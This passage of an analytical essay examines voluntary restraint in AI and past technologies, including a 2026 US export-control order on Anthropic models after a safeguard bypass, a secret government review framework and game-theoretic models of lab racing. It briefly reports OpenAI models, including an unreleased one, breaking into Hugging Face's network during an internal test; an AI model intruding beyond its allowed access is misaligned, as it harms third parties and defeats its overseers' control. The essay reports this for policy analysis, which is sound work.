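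Anthropic seems to have been right about the bypass. The government's stronger complaint was about how the company responded to the warning. Anthropic had spent two months explaining how dangerous this class of model was, and officials could not have known on Thursday night that the weakness was narrow. A source familiar with the officials' thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. A pause of a few days would have done less damage than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. But if officials refused to describe the threat, they asked Anthropic to withdraw a product without telling it what to check.

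The order also took the models away from people who were using them for defence. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* says the NSA was among those affected. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, in Just Security, says allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. Anthropic repeated on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

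### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. About 100 American organizations regained access. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Glasswing's foreign partners still had to wait. Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5.

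Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The State of AI, a news site, reported that he could change the list of approved partners at any time and require licences again. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to keep its commitment, because its customers could lose access overnight.

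The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though the company still considered the weakness minor. The classifier also blocked more of users' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff working beside the testers. It also promised to report serious bypasses of those safeguards quickly, set aside computing capacity and research teams for joint work, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. It is hard to judge how much of this was a concession, because the company described it as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It had been cooperating with the government on pre-release tests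 for nearly two years.

Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would not have liked an open quarrel with a government that could turn off Anthropic's best products.

One of Anthropic's proposals, a common scale for the severity of bypasses, addressed the cause of the dispute. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. According to Anthropic, the bypass Amazon discovered added almost nothing to what weaker models could do. With an agreed scale, the two sides could at least have argued about its severity using the same criteria on June 12.

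### OpenAI's delay and the secret framework

The government treated OpenAI differently, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American AI company. Two White House offices wanted OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners because its abilities were "Mythos-like", in the words of Axios' source. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned.

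According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. It had been showing officials its plans since before the order against Anthropic, so it might well have agreed anyway. But the request came less than two weeks after officials had shown what they might do to a company that refused. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. The company accepted the delay as the quickest route to a wider release.

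That release came about two weeks later, on July 9. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said on July 21 it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Officials were therefore reviewing models case by case before they had finished the procedure Trump ordered.

Officials completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went over the framework with those three companies, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework. AI Now Institute, a research group, also lists the six large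 companies as participants.

The White House decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know it only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, which users cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but that it defines neither condition clearly. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and several agencies would examine them for up to 30 days.

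During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Limiting employees' access could matter a good deal, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. In July, OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one, broke into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. However, the limit would apply only during the review, and a developer could use the model internally for months before submitting it.

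It is also unclear how freely a company can decline. In June an administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government. The official was describing something very similar to a licensing requirement, which Section 3(c) still disclaimed.

In a letter of August 3, five U.S. senators asked the administration what standards and legal powers it was using and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials recorded the changes they requested from developers, especially when the officials mentioned a possible penalty. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and right was calling for publication of the framework. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains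 hidden*. Later that month, most of the large participants also signed the White House Accord.

### Comparable models from rivals

Before Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of its three new models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text. Sol did not fully match Mythos Preview, since in OpenAI's tests it found bugs in two web browsers but could not turn them into a complete attack on its own. Anthropic also had a newer model, Mythos 5, by then.

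Glasswing's first partners therefore had about three months with Mythos Preview before OpenAI put a roughly comparable model on general sale, with its own safeguards. This gave them time to fix some flaws, though probably not all of the 10,000 serious ones they had found by June. OpenAI's release broke no agreement, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos on its own and had not persuaded its competitors to do the same.

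Nextgov reported at the end of June that Chinese developers' open models were beginning to show hacking abilities similar to those of the major American labs' models. Anyone can download an open model, and its developer cannot later withdraw the copies. The August framework does not cover open models, including the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry US officials most.

American safeguards can also push customers towards Chinese models. According to the senators' letter, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models kept refusing to help.

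Anthropic has since given more security professionals access to its strongest models without putting the models on general sale. In October it set up three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.1 as available only to a small set of vetted organizations. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and let organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards.

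## When restraint held and when it failed

The press codes, the scientists' pauses and the companies' pledges are too different for a simple count of successes, but the same five questions apply to all nine cases. Three cases have two rows in the table because each includes two separate attempts. "Held" means that most of those who accepted the restraint kept to it, even if it was unwise, as when American radio stations withheld tornado warnings.

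| Case | How long it had to last | Who could break it | What participants gave up | Could outsiders see a breach? | What the state could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US press code, 1942–45 | Days for a sailing date, years for the bomb | Thousands of newspapers, 925 radio stations | Scoops, some advertising | Yes | Prosecute after publication, refuse radio licences | Held, with thousands of mostly unwitting violations |
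| British D-Notices, since 1912 | No end date | All British media, foreign outlets | Stories or details | Yes, but not the advice | Prosecute, seek injunctions | Mostly held, with a rupture in 1967; Australian copy lapsed |
| Fission papers, 1939 | Until clearly harmless | A few laboratories in several countries | Credit, funding | Yes | Almost nothing | Failed within three months |
| Fission papers, 1940–45 | Until the war ended | American physicists and journals | Credit, for a time | Yes | Possibly prosecute | Held |
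| Aircraft for Japan, 1938 | While the bombing went on | 148 people and companies | Whole sales | Yes, through export licences | Delay other licences | Held for new sales, with one late joiner |
| Oil imports, 1957–59 | No end date | 22 large importers, many newcomers | Cheaper oil, market share | Yes, through monthly figures | Withhold contracts, impose quotas | Failed in under two years |
| Cryptography papers, from 1981 | A short review per paper | A few dozen researchers at first | Usually nothing | Only if a paper appeared | Use export and patent law | Held in the nine known disputes, then faded |
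| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Seven months | Few laboratories | Some months of work | No | Withhold grants | Held, as far as anyone knows |
| Bird flu research, 2012 | 60 days, then a year | A small field | A year of some experiments | No | Withhold grants | Pause held; officials dropped the request to cut papers |
| DNA screening, since 2009 | No end date | More than 700 suppliers | Staff time, some orders | Only by test purchase | Little before 2026 | Leading firms screen, but 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order |
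| AI safety pledges, since 2023 | Until regulation, or no end date | 7 companies, later about 20 | Little so far | Missing reports yes, skipped tests no | Act against deception, pass laws | Patchy; Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Until defenders had fixed flaws | Anthropic, then its rivals | Sales outside the programme | A release yes, internal use no | Impose export controls | Held for about two months before a safeguarded release |

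Twelve attempts are too few to prove much. Seven possible conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so almost any theory of restraint will have a case that supports it. The attempts are also mostly American, and include only those documented well enough for someone to write about them.

This selection may hide successes as well as failures. Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control but mostly forget technologies that nobody built. He notes that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. But governments have an authority over their own programmes that voluntary schemes lack over their members.

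### The arithmetic of a single defector

If each of n actors independently complies with probability p, all of them comply with probability pⁿ. At 95 percent each, five actors have a 77 percent chance of all complying, compared with the 36 percent calculated earlier for twenty editors. To raise the chance for twenty actors to 90 percent, each would need to be 99.5 percent reliable. For two thousand newspapers to reach the same 90 percent, each could fail to comply only about once in 19,000 stories. The American press code could not have met that standard, and it worked partly because few newspapers knew any particular secret.

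A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. Economists usually assume that its total amount is the sum of what people contribute. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) considered "weakest-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution sets the total. His example was a low island where each owner builds a stretch of dike, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Keeping a secret is much the same general problem, because it depends on the least careful person who knows it.

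Hirshleifer predicted that people would provide goods better when the smallest contribution sets the total than they provide ordinary public goods. An owner who neglects his dike cannot rely on his neighbours' higher walls, so he has less reason to leave the work to them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with participants who moved in sequence. As predicted, free riding was lowest when the smallest contribution set the total and highest when the largest did.

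The comparison works less well when the person who breaks the restraint profits from it. The owner of a low dike saves some labour but gets flooded with everyone else, whereas a newspaper that prints a secret gets a scoop and a DNA supplier that skips screening may win a customer. The oil quotas did not depend on the weakest link either, because officials wanted to reduce total imports, so every company that complied helped even if others did not.

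### The unilateralist's curse

A voluntary scheme can fail even if nobody in it is selfish. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

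If each person has a probability q of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. This is the earlier formula applied to honest mistakes instead of broken promises. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50 percent with four people and 97 percent with twenty.

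Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their information, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, each member of a pair should act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. They cite the 1974 moratorium as a case where scientists found a way to decide together.

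The same error can also stop good projects if any one participant can block them. Joliot insisted in 1939 that an agreement cover every capable laboratory, which in effect gave each of them a veto. A pact that needs everyone's consent will fail too often, even if it would benefit everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their advice, since dissenters have often been right. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes that point its main argument. Public-key cryptography is a fairly good example, because the methods that worried the NSA now protect ordinary internet traffic. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures. Their model still helps explain why restraint breaks down, but it offers no way to judge whether a particular secret should be kept.

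Both calculations assume that people decide independently, but in most of these cases they watched one another. If nineteen editors copied a twentieth who held back 95 percent of sensitive stories, all twenty would hold back a given story 95 percent of the time instead of 36 percent. The remaining stories would appear everywhere at once, much as the cable-vetting story did in 1967.

The calculations also assume that a secret is worthless once anyone reveals it, but a delay can be valuable in itself. If each actor has a 1 percent chance of breaking ranks in any month, a group of five will keep a secret for about 20 months on average, and a group of twenty for about five and a half. Either is long enough to protect a troopship's voyage. Microsoft's researchers needed ten months to prepare a defence against AI-designed toxins, which a group of five would probably have given them and a group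 of twenty probably would not.

### Testing the conditions

The cases only weakly support the arithmetic argument that restraint is more likely to hold with few actors. The 1974 moratorium and the review of cryptography papers did involve small fields. But thousands of newspapers followed the American press code, while a handful of laboratories could not agree in 1939, and the AI pledges began with only seven companies. How quickly newcomers can enter seems to matter more than the initial number of participants, as the contrast between aircraft makers and oil importers suggested.

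A capable holdout abroad helped end the 1939 attempt. But from 1940, American physicists withheld papers to keep their results out of German hands, even though German physicists could do the same research. British editors have also continued to take advice on what to withhold despite publication abroad. A foreign holdout limits what restraint can achieve, but participants tend to give up only when the holdout also threatens to take something from them, as it did in 1939 with credit for the discovery.

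In 1974, biologists asked for a pause on two types of experiment until a meeting seven months away. Their success is good evidence for narrow requests with an end date, but the British notices have lasted for decades in general terms, and the oil quotas failed although they gave each large company an exact number of barrels. Precise terms can also leave gaps, as the *Chicago Tribune* found with its Midway story. An end date probably helps most when waiting becomes more burdensome over time. Even then, restraint can continue past the date, as it did when the bird flu researchers kept up a planned 60-day pause for a year.

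Most of the restraint that held required little sacrifice. The aircraft makers are the main exception, because they gave up whole sales. Easy promises can also fail. An AI company can easily invite outsiders to report flaws, yet this was one of the White House commitments that companies kept least well. Whether restraint puts participants at a disadvantage to competitors seems to be a better predictor. American radio stations gave up street interviews together, while oil importers lost business to companies that had not joined. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

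The oil scheme failed even though breaches were visible, because they discouraged the companies that had complied. The biologists' pauses of 1974 and 2012 seem to have held without any inspection, probably because biologists had little to gain from an experiment that nobody could publish. A company, however, can profit from a breach as long as it stays hidden.

A shared enemy helped in 1942. Hirshleifer argued that disasters bring out unselfish behaviour because survival may depend on everyone doing their duty, which makes survival a weakest-link good. But the biologists of 1974 held back without an enemy, and the physicists of 1939 failed to do so although both sides worried about Germany. Oil importers did not hold back either, despite the Cold War. War also changed much else, so patriotism cannot fully explain the restraint of 1942.

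The publication schemes that lasted had someone who could tell a doubtful editor or author whether to go ahead. The physicists of 1939 had no such adviser, only letters and cables between rivals. People sometimes followed the advice without much trust in its source, as cryptographers did with the NSA after years of quarrels. Trust mattered more in Britain, where consultation suffered after the prime minister overruled the committee's secretary. An intermediary achieved less in trade, where the oil administrator could answer any question about quotas but could not stop newcomers from importing.

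The best-supported conditions for restraint to hold are therefore that participants do not lose ground to outsiders, newcomers cannot enter quickly, and a breach is either visible or unprofitable. A dated request and someone to settle doubtful cases also help, mainly when the restraint is on publishing.

### Frontier AI labs

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on September 12, 2026. If each lab independently had a 95 percent chance of complying, there would be an 81 percent chance that all four would. That is encouraging, but 95 percent is a generous assumption because a lab that didn't comply might take the lead. The top models are also very close in ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied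 for first place on one index of ability and that Google was closer to them than it had been since February.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab gains the full benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the baseline, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule for all three labs extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the rule's benefit is lost.

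Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and adjusted the strength of competition until the labs in the model raced at the assumed speed. The result that competition drives most of the racing therefore follows partly from these choices. The percentages are not forecasts, and the mechanism is more persuasive than the numbers because it also matches what happened to the oil importers.

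Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are somewhat more hopeful. In their model, two firms both lose all future profits if the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research and causes a disaster. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, each firm can find it profitable to hold back without any government rule. At risk levels in between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Much then depends on whether company leaders believe the danger is large and expect their rivals to believe it too.

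Restraint is harder to maintain when labs can hide their work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can conceal a new capability, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. AI labs lack the protection the biologists had, because a lab could secretly train a stronger model and use it for its own research without selling it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access to each lab, much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators could make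 hidden breaches much easier to find, provided they can see all of a company's training runs and are allowed to report their findings to someone outside the company.

Competition law is another obstacle, as it was for Sun Oil. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI developers and lists antitrust law and mistrust between competitors among the barriers to coordination. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of precautions OpenAI takes alone, but less clearly so of an agreement with rivals to slow down.

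Newcomers and foreign rivals are probably the largest difficulty for voluntary restraint. Open-weight models closely follow the leading closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap with their unreleased models could be larger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months.

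Governments might restrain foreign rivals by agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two rival states that would both prefer a mutual pause, but each fears being the only one to stop. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That is plausible if both sides slow down by about the same amount, but each would need to know what the other is doing.

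Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain development path, no profitable uses along the way, and a single institution in charge. None of these conditions describes AI very well. Companies already sell each intermediate model, and the revenue helps pay for the next one.

### Withholding, publishing less and slowing down

An AI lab can withhold a finished model, publish less about how it works, or slow the development of new ones. These choices differ in what the lab gives up and how likely they are to succeed, though people often call all of them restraint.

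Withholding a model gives defenders time. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. The public announcement came only nine weeks before the safeguarded release, so he presumably counted from an earlier date. Open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity, so four months is a substantial part of the time available for repairs, but no company acting alone could extend that time to years. Outsiders can also see when a withheld model goes on sale, so withholding is the easiest of the three to check.

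Sharing a withheld model with defenders raises the weakest-link problem again. By June about 150 organizations had received the Mythos preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). If each has a 99 percent chance of keeping its access secure, the chance that all of them do is only 22 percent. However, Anthropic can cut off a compromised account, whereas nobody can take back a published paper or a downloaded model.

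Companies that publish less are doing something similar to what the physicists did in 1940. This takes little sacrifice, because companies often want to keep their methods from competitors anyway, so outsiders cannot easily tell caution from ordinary commercial secrecy. Publishing less may slow foreign rivals, but it can also make a race worse. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to a common pace. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes late, leaves much out and also helps foreign rivals, so the model is a poor argument for publishing everything. But it does suggest that a lab that keeps its research secret should not expect its rivals to slow down.

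Slowing development requires the largest sacrifice from a company, and the table has no close precedent for it. Aircraft makers gave up one customer and oil importers gave up part of their supply, while the biologists who stopped work in 1974 had little to sell and only months to wait. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. The slowdown would have to hold even though each lab could gain by quietly continuing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They said the world still lacked the technical and governance tools for slowing down together, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

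## How state pressure changes compliance and legitimacy

The AI company employees who appealed to the US government in July 2026 hoped it could help competitors slow down together. One way officials can do this is to threaten companies with something worse than restraint if they refuse. Economists have studied such threats mostly in pollution policy, where they can measure what firms did afterwards.

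### What a threat is worth

In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled a regulator who offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement, while the legislature may impose a mandate if the offer fails. In the simplest version, the firm accepts any agreement that costs it no more than the mandate would, multiplied by the probability that the mandate passes. If a mandate would cost the firm 100 and has a 30 percent chance of passing, the firm accepts an agreement that costs up to 30.

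Spending that much can achieve more than 30 percent of what the rule would. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture slides on the model, assumes that firms spend less when they choose their own methods. If voluntary measures cost half as much for the same result, spending 30 percent of the rule's cost would achieve 60 percent of the cuts it would require. A regulator may well prefer that to a 30 percent chance of getting all the cuts.

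Firms concede little when they don't believe a threatened mandate will come. If a firm puts the chance of a mandate at 2 percent, then to avoid it the firm will give up at most 2 percent of what it would lose under the mandate. Many cryptographers cooperated with the NSA even though they had reason to doubt Admiral Inman's warnings of a new law, but sending the agency a paper usually took little sacrifice.

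When the threat of a mandate is vague, companies have to guess how likely it is. If one company puts the chance at 10 percent and its competitor puts it at 50, the same request may persuade only the competitor, which then loses business to the company that ignored it. Vagueness can also make a nervous company hold back more than officials wanted.

A stronger threat of regulation doesn't always produce more voluntary restraint. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models an industry that can cut pollution just enough that campaigners no longer find it worthwhile to push for a law. Suppose a campaign costs a tenth of what the campaigners would gain from the law. By the model's formulas, if the law has a 15 percent chance of passing, the industry makes a third of the cuts the law would require, because the campaigners are easy to satisfy. At 50 percent it does nothing,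 since satisfying them has become expensive and the law may still fail. At 90 percent it makes about 89 percent of the cuts, because it would probably have to make them anyway.

The simple calculation also assumes that accepting the burden ends the threat. If officials act arbitrarily and may impose the rule anyway, the firm should accept only as much burden as the reduction in risk justifies. For example, if restraint lowers the chance of a mandate from 30 percent to 20 percent, the firm should accept at most 10 percent of the mandate's burden. If restraint does not change what officials do, the firm has no reason to accept any burden.

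A firm may also accept an agreement without complying with it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that almost all such agreements are not legally binding, so a firm may sign one just to postpone legislation. Officials can punish noncompliance only later, and people discount later costs. If the firm counts a future cost at 80 percent, the threat that was worth 30 is now worth 24, so the firm might sign an agreement that costs 30 but would not keep it.

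When several firms face the threat of legislation, each would like the others to do enough to prevent it. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) is more optimistic, because in its model some firms still gain by taking part even though the rest stay out. The oil quotas of 1957 began with roughly this kind of partial participation, but the model does not include new firms entering and taking the participants' business.

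### Inspection and threats in practice

The American version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, began in 1989 without outside inspection. The main trade association required its members to join. Companies set their own targets and sent in an annual self-assessment signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but never had.

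*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with non-members between 1987 and 1996. It used the emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

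Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so it is safer to say that the programme did not help than that it did harm. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in the same years, so anyone who looked only at members' progress could easily have credited it to the programme.

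Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier, and they may have improved in areas the study did not measure, such as preventing accidents. But the finding is consistent with the suspicion that some firms joined for protection from criticism. King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear power industry's safety institute, which twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator. The regulator did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. By 2002 the chemical association had added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

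Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these plants had promised to find, report and correct their own violations in return for lower penalties. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

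Inspection helped and explicit threats did not, though both are forms of pressure. Inspectors check what a plant does after it has promised, and if they also visit its competitors, an honest plant is less likely to lose business to a careless one. When an official demands a promise under threat, managers give it mainly to make the official go away, and the promise alone gets them much of what they wanted. A threat may also weaken the motives of managers who would have kept the promise because they thought it right.

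Another possible explanation is that officials threatened the plants they already distrusted. Short and Toffel could control for a plant's past compliance, but officials may have known about problems missing from the data.

Threats can work. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2008), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, found that the threat of regulation reduced emissions among American metal finishers, while a voluntary programme had little effect. The threatened rule would have covered the whole industry, so no firm could escape it by making a promise and then doing nothing. A company threatened on its own may be able to escape that way, and the threat also gives its competitors a chance to gain at its expense.

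### Consent, publicity, appeal and equal treatment

Officials can frighten companies into obeying a request that nobody has good reason to accept as fair, so compliance is poor evidence of legitimacy. Consent is better evidence if refusing was a real option. For example, the cryptographers' representatives helped write the 1981 review plan, and authors remained free to publish. OpenAI's agreement to delay GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence because it came so soon after the export control order against Anthropic.

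The participants' consent is not enough to make restraint legitimate, because the restraint may harm other people. Listeners in the path of a tornado, for example, had no say in the weather rules that broadcasters agreed to in 1942. An American agency usually has to publish a draft of an ordinary regulation and consider the public's comments, but an official can request voluntary restraint without doing either.

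A government can publish its rules while keeping the protected information secret. Price's office published its press code while it was hiding the atomic bomb, whereas Britain hid the existence of its D-Notice committee for almost half a century. The AI framework of August 2026 also remained unpublished. Officials could reasonably keep the test questions secret, since developers might train their models to pass, but that is a poor reason for hiding which models the framework covers, who decides, and what a company can do if it disagrees.

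Authors and editors most need a way to appeal when officials are wrong. The cryptographers' plan gave authors an appeal panel, but British editors had nowhere to appeal when the prime minister overruled the committee's secretary in the Pincher affair.

Unequal treatment hurts both legitimacy and compliance, as Price recognized when he gave all radio stations the same code. In 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models but asked OpenAI to restrict its own. Anthropic's model was already on sale and OpenAI's was not, but the government had published no criteria, so outsiders could not tell whether that was the reason for the different treatment.

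### Persuasion and coercion in American law

The First Amendment lets American officials criticize speech and try to persuade private companies to stop carrying it, but it bars them from using threats to suppress it. In *Bantam Books* (1963), the case about Rhode Island's lists of objectionable books, the Supreme Court considered how the state commission's notices worked in practice, even though the commission lacked formal power.

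Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, was investigating insurers over policies sold through the National Rifle Association. The group alleged that she told executives at Lloyd's of London she would be less interested in their other violations if they stopped doing business with it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The justices considered her wording and tone, her power over the insurers, whether they took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences for refusing. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so it did not decide whether Vullo had made the threat.

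A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the court threw out a suit by two states and five social media users over the Biden administration's contacts with the platforms. By six votes to three, the justices held that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the platforms' decisions or were likely to cause the plaintiffs harm in future. The platforms had started removing some of the material at issue before officials contacted them, and had their own reasons to do so. The court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

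After these cases, a clear threat from a regulator is unlawful if it aims to suppress protected speech, but the victims may not be able to prove it. The company that received the threat has the best evidence, but it often prefers to stay on good terms with the regulator. The people it silenced may not know about the conversation or may be unable to show that it changed anything. When the subject is classified, they are even less likely to find out.

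Much voluntary restraint has little to do with speech. An oil importer could not have relied on *Bantam Books* when officials threatened to take away its government contracts. It would have had to argue that the officials lacked legal authority or had followed the wrong procedure, as Eastern States did without success in 1958.

### The Pentagon punishes a refusal

In 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up a restraint on the use of its Claude models. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using the models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, recounts that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 26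 Anthropic rejected his three-day ultimatum to accept that language.

Hegseth could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, but he and President Trump went much further. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On March 6 the department ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

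Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban to the California court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for other work, and could use it under a general licence to write software for military systems. A contractor who knew only the original announcement had good reason to drop Anthropic altogether.

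The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won a preliminary injunction in California on March 26, but on April 8 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a war, according to MeriTalk.

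The California court ruled for Anthropic again in August, this time after the government had submitted its evidence. "The record is slim," the court wrote. It found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation 2-1, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude was a security risk of the kind the law covered. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger. Anthropic is now legally both a victim of retaliation and a legitimate security risk, and both rulings can stand because they concern different laws.

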